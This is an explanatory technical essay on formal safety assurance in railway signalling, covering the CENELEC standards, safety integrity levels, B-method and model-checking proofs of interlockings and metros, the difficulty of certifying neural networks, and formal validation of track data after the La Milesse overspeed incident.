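# From Railway Signalling to Broader AI Guarantees: Extending Formal Safety Assurance to Learned Components

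## What a safety guarantee means on the railway

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains apart, sets their routes and stops them when they go too far or too fast. Computers now run most of it. Rail is one of the few industries where engineers routinely prove mathematically that such software obeys its safety rules before it enters passenger service. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to the early 1990s. Each proof depends on a specification, an exact written statement of what a system must and must not do. A learned component, such as a neural network, learns its behaviour from data and usually has no such statement. Engineers now want to use learned components in trains, aircraft and many other systems, and it is unclear how much of the railway's kind of assurance can extend to them.

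### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a stated system keeps a stated property, under stated assumptions and with a stated degree of confidence. Nobody can check a guarantee that leaves out any of these four parts.

At a level crossing on a single-track line, the system is the controller that lowers the barriers. The property is that the barriers are down whenever a train is on the crossing. The assumptions are that no train exceeds 120 km/h, that a track sensor reports every train 1,000 metres before the crossing, and that the barriers need at most 20 seconds to come down. A train at 120 km/h covers 1,000 metres in 30 seconds, so a controller that reacts at once has the barriers down at least ten seconds before the train arrives. An engineer who has watched 500 simulated trains and one who has a machine-checked proof can both claim that the property holds under these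 assumptions, but with different levels of confidence.

The formal version is short:

S ∥ E ⊨ P

S is the system, E is its environment (here the trains, the sensor and the barrier motor) and P is the property. The line is read as "system together with environment satisfies property" and means that P holds in every possible run of the two together. The assumptions are part of E, which includes trains travelling at 120 km/h but none at 200 km/h.

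Confidence is separate from the formula. It depends on how well somebody checked the formula and on whether S and E resemble the real crossing. In *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues make the second point about model checking, an automatic method for deciding whether a model satisfies a property. They say that trust in the finished system comes largely from trust in the model, so the model has to represent both the system and its surroundings suitably. For example, if wet leaves on the rail can hide a train from the sensor but E doesn't include leaves, the crossing is dangerous even though the proof is correct.

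Dropping an assumption makes a guarantee broader. Without the speed cap, the same controller works up to 180 km/h, the speed at which the train arrives just as the barriers finish lowering. At 200 km/h the train arrives after 18 seconds, while the barriers are still moving. The uncapped claim is therefore false for this controller, and the railway must either move the sensor further out or have another system enforce the cap.

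Adding requirements to the property also broadens the guarantee. A controller that lowers the barriers once and never raises them again satisfies P, so road users will want to add that the barriers rise after the train has gone. They might then ask that no person or car be on the crossing when a train arrives. To meet that requirement, the system has to detect people, probably with a camera and a neural network, and no engineer can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a person.

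A guarantee can also cover a larger class of systems. A supplier would rather prove the claim once for every crossing it will configure from the same software, including those with two tracks, where a second train may approach as the first one leaves. Seisenberger and colleagues note that verification over all configurations is undecidable in general (no algorithm can settle every case), so people have to simplify the model and do part of the work by hand. The broader claim implies the narrower one but not the reverse, so two guarantees described in the same words can differ greatly in value.

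### Hazards, rates and integrity levels

Motors burn out and relays stick, so a railway also needs to quantify risk. The vocabulary comes from EN 50129, the signalling standard of the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Its 2024 draft (*Railway Application*, 2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident. A raised barrier in front of a train is a hazard whether or not a car is there. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk", which is much weaker than the absence of accidents. A safe state is a condition the system can retreat to without danger, such as a stopped train.

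The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that a railway accepts for a function. CENELEC's *Railway applications*, an older guide from 2007, explains how to divide the tolerable rate for each hazard among the functions whose failure could cause it, then use a table to find the safety integrity level (SIL) for each function. Suppose a railway tolerates a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for "train meets raised barrier", and a failure of either the detection or the controller alone can cause this hazard. The two failure rates add, so each function might be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is in the band for SIL 4, the strictest level.

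Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, give the bands in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The last column converts them into the average time between dangerous failures of one continuously running unit.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and function | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
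| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

The Alstom team describes SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is accurate only at the strict end of the SIL 4 band. Failures also become more frequent as installations are added, so a thousand crossings that each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour will together produce a dangerous failure about every 11 years. The team reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, speed control and the interlocking (the system that prevents conflicting routes) are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3.

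CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the software standard known as EN 50716, treats every software fault as systematic, meaning that the same circumstances produce the same error each time. Because software does not wear out, a supplier has no burn-out rate to measure, and the SIL instead sets how rigorously the supplier must develop the program.

### Which standard governs what

EN 50126 covers the whole railway system, from concept to disposal. Its second part, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), gives methods for assessing risk, deriving safety requirements and setting SILs for electronic functions. It specifies no approval process and no numerical targets, so the tolerable rate for each hazard has to come from elsewhere.

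EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their hardware, especially the evidence a supplier must present before a railway accepts a system. The current edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), was published in May 2026 and replaces the 2018 edition.

Software has its own standard, EN 50716, which in 2023 replaced EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for software on board trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the old standards. EN 50128 will still be cited for a long time, because CENELEC lets suppliers reuse software they developed under it.

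In EN 50716, CENELEC grades dozens of techniques for each SIL, from "mandatory" down to "not recommended". It highly recommends formal methods, which are mathematically exact ways of describing and analysing a system, at every SIL from 1 to 4. A supplier can still choose not to use them, because nine other modelling techniques, including state diagrams and decision tables, have the same grade and the supplier needs to pick only one of the ten. Formal proof of the program itself is graded separately. It is recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, where a supplier may use static analysis (inspection of the code without running it) instead. Testing is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 whichever the supplier chooses.

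### Proof, measurement and judgement

A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a model or program meets its specification in every case the model covers. Testing and simulation, according to ter Beek and colleagues, give only partial or probabilistic evidence. For the crossing controller, a proof would show that no sequence of sensor signals within the model makes the program raise the barriers in front of a train. It would not cover the motor or show that the specification was the right one. CENELEC states that nobody yet knows how to prove that a reasonably complex safety program is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. Seisenberger and colleagues add that the proving tools can themselves contain bugs.

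Engineers measure a failure rate by counting failures over operating time. If a barrier motor runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, and such failures occur at random at a constant rate, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/T. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour this way takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34 years with a thousand motors. Few suppliers can wait that long, and the result may no longer apply if the motor or climate changes.

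Somebody must then decide whether the system as a whole is acceptable, since proofs and failure rates don't settle that. The supplier presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The safety case includes proofs, failure rates, test reports, the log of known hazards and the conditions that the user must respect, such as the speed cap. EN 50129 allows for generic and specific safety cases, so a supplier can argue once for its controller and then show at each site that the conditions hold.

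EN 50716 also requires an independent assessor for every function from SIL 1 upwards, who judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. The assessor may work for the supplier or the customer but must be outside the project team, so that neither colleagues nor commercial interests influence the judgement. A safety authority then authorises operation. An assessor can accept the whole proof and still reject the crossing, for example because nobody has shown that the sensor detects a light maintenance trolley.

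### Why a learned component does not fit

A camera and a neural network at the crossing would raise a problem that CLEARSY (2026), a French safety-engineering company, summarizes in a set of slides. EN 50126 bases safety on how people build the system, EN 50129 on dealing with every logged error as exhaustively as possible, and EN 50716 on each piece of software matching its detailed specification. Training, however, produces a new design that nobody knows in advance. The company calls the standards difficult to apply to machine learning and adds "impossible" with a question mark.

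The first thing a learned component lacks is a specification. In the process behind EN 50716, engineers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture, then into components, and verify each step against the one above. The requirement "Report every person on the crossing" does not break down this way. According to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, by Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens (2025), self-driving trains pose a further difficulty because they work in an open world that is hard to specify beforehand and that changes during the life of the train.

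*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, observes that instructions determine what a conventional program does, while data determine what a learned component does. A reviewer can read the whole program that runs a neural network and find only multiplications and additions. Whether the network detects a child in a dark coat depends on millions of numbers set during training, and on whether the training pictures included enough such children.

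Small changes in the input can also alter the output. An attacker can adjust a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference and the network names a different object. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe methods that certify a network against this, with a guarantee of the form

‖δ‖ < c ⟹ f(x + δ) = f(x)

That is, no disturbance δ smaller than c changes the network's answer f for the picture x. This guarantee covers only one picture at a time, and it can hold even when the answer is wrong.

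The Alstom team also compares the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models with the SIL rates. The gap is real, although accuracy is measured per prediction and SIL rates per hour. A network that is 99% accurate and processes one image per second makes 36 mistakes an hour, while SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. But many of those mistakes are harmless, and several images of the same person give the network several chances to detect that person. Converting accuracy into a hazard rate requires a model of how mistakes cluster.

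CENELEC gives its own position in Annex C of EN 50716, which offers guidance and sets no requirements. The annex names four challenges it calls hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. First, the training data must be complete and accurate enough that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service. Second, engineers must verify trained software whose structure they cannot see or analyse, so they do not know what their tests have covered. Third, they must check that the network "has learned the correct function", even though networks are used because they generalise to cases nobody defined. Fourth, they must deal with adversarial pictures, which CENELEC attributes partly to networks learning statistical correlations rather than causes. The second challenge looks overstated, since the certification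 methods that the Alstom team describes can analyse a trained network, though only for limited properties.

The annex treats writing the training program and the platform that runs the finished network as ordinary software engineering, subject to the usual rules. Those rules need additions to cover the training process and the network it produces, and in 2023 CENELEC saw no generally recognised good practice for either.

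The table of techniques for software architecture therefore lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. A supplier may still use AI if it records its reasons, but in practice suppliers have avoided doing so. Seisenberger and colleagues concluded that AI-based systems could not in general be certified under the CENELEC standards of the time, and according to the Alstom team, in 2026 railways still used AI only where safety did not depend on it.

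CENELEC's April 2026 draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, would leave the grade unchanged. It would clarify that the table covers functions that run in service and does not directly apply to the tools engineers use to write or check software, including generative AI. For tools that rely on changing models, it would have suppliers consider recording the versions so that they can reproduce old results. The draft was open for comment until 26 June 2026.

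### Grades of automation

How much a railway needs learned components depends on how much of the driver's work it wants to automate and on the type of track. The industry classifies trains by grades of automation (GoA), from 0 to 4. At GoA 0 the driver runs on sight. At GoA 1 the driver drives, and equipment brakes the train if it passes a limit. At GoA 2 the train starts and stops by itself, while a driver in the cab watches the line and steps in when something goes wrong. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant is on board. At GoA 4 there are no staff on board.

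GoA 4 does not by itself require AI. Paris Métro Line 14 runs without drivers on a closed track, and engineers proved its safety software using conventional formal methods. A regional line has level crossings, fallen trees and people taking short cuts, so a person or a system has to watch for them. Zeller and Schnitzer argue that traditional automation alone cannot do this, and their project, safe.trAIn, set out to build the safety argument for a learned obstacle detector.

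## Interlockings and driverless metros with proven software

Line 14's software is too large to follow in full, but its proof has the same form as the proof for a very small interlocking that contains no AI and fits on a page.

### A station with one set of points

In a simple example station, two platform tracks join into a single exit track at a set of points, movable rails that connect the exit to one platform at a time. Route 1, from platform 1 to the exit, needs the points set straight, while route 2, from platform 2 to the exit, needs them set to diverge. Each platform has a signal at its end. A track circuit, which detects a train by the current its wheels carry between the rails, shows whether the section around the points is clear.

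Six variables with two values each describe the whole station:

- L1 and L2 are true when the interlocking has locked route 1 or route 2, meaning that it has reserved the route for a train.
- G1 and G2 are true when signal 1 or signal 2 is green.
- P is the position of the points, straight or diverging.
- T is the state of the section, clear or occupied.

The safety rule is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it always holds:

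1. ¬(L1 ∧ L2)
2. G1 ⟹ L1 ∧ P = straight
3. G2 ⟹ L2 ∧ P = diverging

The interlocking never locks both routes, and a signal is green only when its route is locked and its points are set correctly. The two signals are therefore never green together.

To prove this, an engineer first checks that the invariant holds in the starting state, with no route locked and both signals red. Then, for each event that can change the state, the engineer assumes that the invariant holds before the event and shows that it holds afterwards. The table does this for route 1, and the same argument applies to route 2 with the routes swapped.

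| Event | Allowed when | Effect | Why the invariant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock route 1 | Neither route is locked | L1 becomes true | L2 is false |
| Set points for route 1 | L1 is true, signal 1 is red, section is clear | P becomes straight | Both signals are red |
| Turn signal 1 green | L1 is true, P is straight, section is clear | G1 becomes true | Line 2 asks for exactly these conditions |
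| Turn signal 1 red | Always | G1 becomes false | Line 2 restricts only green signals |
| Train passes signal 1 | Signal 1 is green | T becomes occupied, G1 becomes false | Same reason |
| Train leaves the section | Section is occupied | T becomes clear | The invariant does not mention T |
| Release route 1 | L1 is true, signal 1 is red, section is clear | L1 becomes false | Signal 1 is red, so route 1 need not be locked |

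The second row shows why it helps to assume that the invariant holds before the event. Moving the points while signal 2 is green would break line 3. But route 1 is locked, so route 2 is not (line 1), and signal 2 must be red (line 3). Once every row has such an argument, the invariant holds no matter how long the station runs or in what order the events occur.

Suppose a programmer shortens the release rule to "release route 1 when the section is clear", thinking that a clear section means the train has gone. The section is also clear before the train sets off, so the interlocking can lock route 1, set the points, turn signal 1 green and then release the route at once. Signal 1 is now green with no locked route behind it, which breaks line 2. The interlocking can then lock route 2, move the points and turn signal 2 green as well, giving two trains permission to enter the same section. A test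 in which every train departs promptly would miss this error.

An invariant can also be true but too weak to prove by induction. Suppose the engineer had written only "the signals are never both green". This rule holds in a state where signal 1 is green without a locked route, signal 2 is red, route 2 is locked and the points are diverging, but the next event could turn signal 2 green. The correct interlocking never reaches that state, but the induction cannot exclude it until the engineer adds the conditions about locking. Finding such conditions is a large part of the work.

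### Refinement and proof obligations

The B method builds software around proofs of this kind. The first model describes what the software must achieve. Each later model, called a refinement, is closer to a program and must not do anything the previous one ruled out. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial, who invented the method, compares the models to an engineer's blueprints, which start out general and gain detail.

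The first model of the toy station might treat the locked routes as a mathematical set with at most one member. The next might replace the set with a table of true and false entries, and link the two by requiring that an entry is true exactly when its route is in the set. The engineer then has to show that every operation on the table matches the corresponding operation on the set. The last model contains only constructs that a code generator can translate directly into a programming language such as Ada.

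The software tool generates proof obligations from the models. These are small theorems to be proved, such as "releasing route 1 preserves line 2". The main tool, Atelier B, proves most of them automatically, and an engineer guides it through the rest. The tool itself must be trusted to some extent. According to Lecomte, in *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, its main prover uses 2,600 inference rules, and a second prover can prove 80% of them. The correctness of the remaining 500 or so has to be justified another way.

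### Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle

RATP, the Paris transport operator, turned to formal proof because its first computerised train-control system, SACEM, behaved unsafely in track trials even after validation. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) describes how software experts used proofs, without any tools, to find and fix faults that the tests had missed. RATP then paid to turn Atelier B into an industrial product, and in 1995 it required the supplier of Line 14 to use the B method.

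On Line 14, the proved software locates trains, supervises their speed, brakes them and handles the connections to the interlocking and platform doors. The driverless shuttle at Roissy airport followed, using a process that Siemens had created for Line 14, according to Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021). Abrial gives figures for both:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
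|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of generated Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Estimated effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

People therefore guided about 2,250 proofs for Line 14 and 1,440 for the larger Roissy program. Abrial credits a semi-automatic refinement tool for much of the improvement. He estimated the effort figures by assuming a pace of 15 proofs per working day, and they exclude the time spent writing the models.

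Neither project ran unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code in isolation, on the proved parts, though engineers still tested the assembled systems. The proved parts made up about a third of each program, and each ran as a single uninterrupted task that repeated in a fixed cycle, a much simpler structure than most modern software has.

Bonvoisin reported in 2016 that Line 14's software had not needed modification since it entered service in 1998. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) adds that the train-control software, first developed with B, still protects the line after its extension. This record is good, but it cannot establish SIL 4 by itself. If all 17 trains that Abrial lists for the line had run day and night from October 1998 to June 2024, they would have accumulated nearly four million hours. By the 3/T rule, with failures treated as random, that would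 show a dangerous failure rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The SIL 4 claim depends on the proof and on how the system was developed.

Software that suppliers developed without B provides better evidence that proof finds bugs that tests miss. European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring B in later tenders, so it developed PERF, a method that translates finished software into a formal model and proves properties of it. According to Bonvoisin, every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and RATP could fix them before the trains carried passengers.

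### Model checking an interlocking

For interlockings, RATP mostly turned to model checking instead of B. Bonvoisin (2017) explains in the slides *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that RATP had tried modelling interlockings in B, but the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and no supplier used it for computerised interlockings.

In its simplest form, a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible event until no new states appear, so it doesn't need a cleverly chosen invariant. The toy station has 2⁶ = 64 combinations of values, and the correct interlocking reaches only 10 of them. With the faulty release rule, the checker soon reaches a bad state and returns the sequence of events that led there.

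Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of possible combinations of values. A British mainline interlocking has around 2,000 such variables, which gives 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 600 digits. Ter Beek and colleagues report that this growth, known as state explosion, long confined the standard model checkers to small stations.

Researchers found several ways around it. One uses locality. Whether a green signal at the west end of a station is safe usually depends on a few nearby points and track circuits, so the checker can ignore variables that cannot affect the answer. Another is decomposition, in which engineers cut the railway network into smaller ones and verify the interlocking for each. In *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori apply it to networks on which model checking may otherwise fail. Engineers also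 need to justify the cuts, since a hazard could involve both sides of a boundary.

A third technique, k-induction, uses the kind of argument in the table. The tool checks that the property holds for the first k steps. It then assumes that the property has held for k steps in a row and tries to prove it for the next one. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger k can rule out impossible states that block an ordinary proof, because no long enough run of safe steps leads to them. The tool uses a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, so it doesn't have to list all the states.

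Ter Beek and colleagues report that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens are among the companies that now routinely model-check interlockings. One model-checking tool was trialled alongside conventional testing on Paris line 3bis in 2009 and then entered production use for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

### SafeCap on British projects

Most computer-based interlockings on British main lines are Solid State Interlockings, a design from the 1980s. The core software is the same everywhere, but signalling engineers write a separate program, known as the data, for each site. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes SafeCap, a tool that reads this program and the track plan in the engineers' own formats and tries to prove about 50 invariants. One invariant is that the program commands points to move only after confirming that the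 track over them is clear.

SafeCap splits the program into individual state updates, typically about 10,000, and checks whether each one preserves each invariant. This gives some 500,000 small conditions to prove instead of 2²⁰⁰⁰ states to examine. On three projects, the checks took 3, 37 and 265 seconds on a 16-core PC. The prover failed on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable conditions, so an interlocking of typical size would produce fewer than 50 false alarms from such failures.

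By 2022 the team had verified 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in live signalling projects. In the six trials, SafeCap consistently found known errors, some of them planted, within minutes, where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks. The violations it reported fell into four groups:

- Some were plain errors that the engineers had to correct.
- Some were vulnerabilities, where the layout was safe only because of a rule elsewhere in the program. A later change to seemingly unrelated data could have removed that protection.
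- Others were deliberate exceptions, for example to let one train couple to another.
- The rest were false alarms, often because the program checked one condition and inferred others from it.

Iliasov and colleagues do not say how many findings were in each group, so their results do not show how often live data contained a dangerous error. SYSTRA, the engineering firm that co-developed the tool, says on its page *SafeCap* that some of the errors the tool can find could lead to serious accidents if they reached service.

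SafeCap guarantees only that the program obeys the listed signalling principles. Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove outright that trains on a main line will not collide. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, trains brake differently, and some movements deliberately bring two trains together. The principles take this into account, for instance by keeping a stretch of track free beyond a red signal.

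SafeCap was also only advisory in 2022. Manual checks and tests continued, and the developers were still building the safety case that would let SafeCap replace some of them. The main hazard in that safety case is a false negative, a serious error in the data that the tool fails to report. Iliasov, Laibinis and Romanovsky (2023) reported in *The SafeCap trajectory* that the tool had been used on a large number of commercial projects.

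### What proof costs

Siemens used the B method on New York's Canarsie line, where trains with and without the new control system shared the track. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the method at first seemed an extra burden, but the Siemens team concluded that the total cost from specification to certification was lower than with conventional development. RATP found that replacing validation tests with after-the-fact proof cut its overall validation work by roughly 25%. Bonvoisin says the first use of proof on a project costs about as much as conventional methods, and the saving comes later, when engineers change the software and can rerun the proof.

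These figures come from organisations that had already chosen formal methods, and neither describes a system built both ways for comparison. SafeCap's minutes of computing also exclude the time a formal-methods expert sometimes spends adjusting the proof strategy and the time a signalling engineer spends interpreting the findings. If the savings were large and easy to obtain, the methods would probably have spread further. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, still call industrial applications exceptions to the rule, citing untrained staff, difficulty fitting the methods into existing development and a lack of market demand. The method is well established in radio-based metros, however, and Lecomte puts Atelier B's worldwide share at about 30%.

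### Assumptions that software proof leaves out

The proof for the toy station does not cover one danger. A signaller can turn signal 1 red when an approaching train is too close to stop. Because the section is still clear and the signal is red, the interlocking may release the route and move the points in front of the train. The invariant holds throughout because it does not account for braking distance.

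Event-B, an extension of the B method, addresses such problems by modelling the trains, drivers and equipment together with the software. Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, describe its use on a new control system in which trains and trackside computers communicate by radio. Their team proved that each train always has a protection zone that its own brakes keep it from leaving. The zones never overlap and contain no unlocked points. The proof is again by induction, over every event that extends, shrinks or splits a zone.

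The usual remedy for the rolling train is to delay unlocking the route. After cancelling a route with a train nearby, the interlocking waits long enough for the train either to stop or to reach the track circuit past the signal, which keeps the route locked. Writing the proof revealed an assumption about where the equipment is placed. A driver very close to the signal can no longer see it, and the track circuit may begin slightly beyond it. If a train is standing in that gap when the route is cancelled, the driver does not see the red light and the interlocking does not detect the train. When the delay ends, the route unlocks, and the driver may pull away over moving points. The track circuit therefore has to begin very near the signal, and a proof about the software cannot ensure that it does.

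The main product was a "book of assumptions" in plain English that indicated who could check each one. Some concern drivers, who must run on sight to the next signal after restarting a failed train manually. Another is physical: the system measures speed partly from an axle that has brakes but no motor, and assumes that this axle never spins faster than the train is moving. The assumption can fail if the train slows sharply on a slippery rail while the axle is turning fast, but experts judged that case unrealistic. Such judgements matter because, as Sabatier and Burdy point out, if an accident must be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, each assumption must fail at least that rarely.

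RATP ordered a similar analysis of Octys, its own radio-based system for existing metro lines. Different companies supply the parts, so the system could be unsafe even if every part met its specification. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) gives an example involving a feature meant to reduce delays. When a track circuit fails, it shows "occupied", which is safe but holds up trains. Octys can correct this by tracking each train's position in software and reporting to the interlocking when the section is free. But the extra processing takes time, and the interlocking could fail to register a train as it moves from one section to the next.

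Let Tmax be the longest time the interlocking takes to notice that a train has entered a section, and Tmin the shortest time it takes to notice that a train has left one. Suppose the front of a train enters section 1 at time a, and its rear leaves section 0 at time b. The interlocking sees section 1 as occupied by a + Tmax at the latest, and section 0 as free at b + Tmin at the earliest. To avoid a gap, the first must not come after the second:

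a + Tmax ≤ b + Tmin, or Tmax − Tmin ≤ b − a

Where the sections adjoin, b − a is the time the train takes to travel its own length. The shortest train at the highest speed gives the strictest case:

Tmax − Tmin ≤ MinLength / MaxSpeed

For a 60-metre train at 20 metres per second, the limit is three seconds. The old equipment took about 0.2 seconds to report a train, so nobody had to consider the limit. With the new function, a longer delay could let the interlocking unlock points ahead of a moving train. Octys's settings satisfied the condition, but the design documents did not explicitly state the condition or the reasoning behind it. An engineer could later have changed a setting without knowing that safety depended on it.

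Déharbe and colleagues also tested their models by removing assumptions that the informal argument needed and checking that the proof then failed. If a proof still succeeds without a necessary assumption, the model probably contains a mistake. Lecomte reports that follow-up projects of this kind found several errors on networks already in operation.

Code still needs its own proof when a system is analysed in Event-B. In the Flushing analysis, the team assumed that the programs carried out their algorithms correctly, without reviewing the source code. They worked out the overall behaviour of the interlocking from the wiring diagrams, but assumed rather than proved that the wiring produces it. The configuration data also needed checking separately.

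### How special is rail?

The toy interlocking can always satisfy its invariant by keeping both signals red. Much of railway safety depends on being able to stop the trains when equipment fails or information is missing. Lifts and many factory robots have a similar safe state, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Even on the railway, a safe state reduces capacity, which is why RATP wanted the Octys function that introduced the timing problem.

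A metro operator also controls most of the environment. Trains cannot steer off the track, and the operator chooses their length, speed and brakes, so it can enforce an assumption such as MinLength once someone has written it down. Operators of closed mines and automated warehouses have comparable control. Main-line operators have less, which is partly why SafeCap's guarantee is narrower than the one for Flushing.

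Systems outside rail also have finite states. Abrial names smart cards, file transfer and nuclear plant control among the systems that suit his method, and Lecomte mentions that it is occasionally used to certify smart cards. Not all railway proofs depend on finite states, since the Flushing proof handles continuous speeds and distances through worst-case limits. The division of the problem into small parts matters more. Each SafeCap question concerns one update and one rule, whereas a neural network's output may depend on millions of numbers at once.

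The written rules are the hardest feature of railway signalling to find elsewhere. Iliasov and colleagues justify their invariants by tracing them to signalling standards, which rest on expert review and more than two centuries of railway operation. Other industries' standards may not contain the rule a proof needs. Abrial read a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system that never mentioned avoiding false alarms, because its writers thought everybody knew that. Railway documents have such gaps too, as in Octys, but the proof team there could question engineers at RATP and Siemens who knew the design. A team examining a trained neural network can question the people who trained it, but those people did not design the rules it follows and may not know them.

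## Language models that draft rules for checking train-control data

Signalling software that has been proved correct still relies on data that people enter separately for each line, such as speed limits and the positions of signals. On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks near La Milesse at 165 km/h, over points whose geometry allows only 100 km/h. The driver had obeyed the signalling, which displayed a limit of 170 km/h.

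### One wrong number

The line uses ETCS, the European Train Control System, in which a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends trains their permitted speed and distance. ETCS brakes a train that exceeds either. France's land-transport accident investigators, BEA-TT, trace the error to data entry in their *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021). An operator had spent a month typing the line's data from paper plans. For this crossover, they typed 170, the usual value on French high-speed lines, instead of 100.

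Several later steps could have caught the mistake:

- Two people in turn compared the typed file with the plans. They found 33 errors in the data for this radio block centre, but both missed this one. One of them told the investigators that nobody had questioned the points, because on high-speed lines they all allow 170.
- A subcontractor checked the data again, but against the typed file instead of the plans. An automatic check then used the subcontractor's approved data as its reference.
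- Laboratory tests confirmed that the radio block centre sent the stored limit. They did not examine whether the limit was right.
- In April 2017 a test train was due to use the crossover, but it stayed on its original track, and the test reports did not mention the change.

A checker had found the same mistake at two other crossovers on the line, but the supplier had no procedure for passing on such findings. BEA-TT concluded that the train had not been at risk of derailing. The error was discovered only because the jolt threw a barman off balance and the driver mentioned it to a manager the next day.

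The supplier, Hitachi Rail STS, had not used formal methods on these radio block centres, but a proof of the software would not have prevented the event. Such a proof has the form

A(d) ⟹ (S(d) ∥ E ⊨ P)

where d is the data for one line, S(d) is the software running with those data and A(d) is what the proof assumes about them. If P is "no train receives a limit above the safe speed", A(d) has to include "every stored limit is safe for its piece of track". At La Milesse that assumption was false, so the proof would have been correct and would have guaranteed nothing. Somebody has to establish A(d) again for every line. BEA-TT recommended that Hitachi study formal methods for this purpose and invited other suppliers to do the same.

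Correct data can also fail to reach the train. The British investigation report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes four trains that ran in October 2017 while the signalling system was not sending temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Checking the data files before service does not detect this kind of failure.

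### Formal data validation

For Paris Line 14, engineers kept the software and its data in one B project. Suppliers later separated the two so that they could change the data without recompiling the program. People then checked the data by hand. In *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways*, Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012) estimated that checking 100,000 items against 200 rules this way takes more than six months. A program for checking Line 14's data had grown to over 300,000 lines of code, and RATP found it too hard to adapt to other metro lines.

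Formal data validation replaces such programs with a list of rules and a general tool. Engineers write each rule as a logical statement in the mathematical language of the B method, and the tool evaluates the rule on every item it applies to. This is simpler than proving software because the data are finite and do not change from one step to the next, so no induction is needed.

CLEARSY built an early tool of this kind, OVADO, for RATP. It checked the data for Paris line 13 against 125 rules in five minutes. Siemens used ProB, a model checker that can also search for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Ter Beek and colleagues report that in a first trial, Siemens expected ProB to find three errors in deliberately corrupted data. It found four, and the extra one was a real defect that manual review had missed. CLEARSY's current product, the CLEARSY Data Solver, also uses ProB.

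Lecomte and colleagues reported in 2020 that these tools cut the checking from about six months to minutes, not counting the time people spend writing the rules. That time is significant because engineers had by then written more than 2,500 rules, and the French railway SNCF needed another 2,500 for its main lines. Most rules fit on a page, but some run to ten. Independent engineers read each rule and test that it rejects every kind of bad data it should.

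### Tool class T2

A bug in the checking tool could hide an error in the data. The older software standard, EN 50128, classifies tools by the harm their faults can do. A T2 tool helps test or verify a system, and its faults "can fail to reveal defects but cannot directly create errors" in the software that runs. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can end up in the program or its data, so the standard requires more evidence for it.

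In *Who watches the watchers*, Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel (2014) describe testing ProB for use as a T2 tool. In one method, they made ProB search for counterexamples to more than 500 known mathematical laws. They then planted four bugs in ProB to see which tests would catch them. Checking the laws exposed three. The fourth bug made ProB skip some values during a search, which is especially dangerous in data validation because the skipped value may be the faulty one. The law checks missed this bug because it made ProB skip the counterexamples too, but separate unit tests caught it.

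A second, independently written tool gives further protection. *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools* (2014) presents one that rechecks ProB's results, although it was still too slow for some industrial models. Several data validation tools now in use have a second toolchain of this kind.

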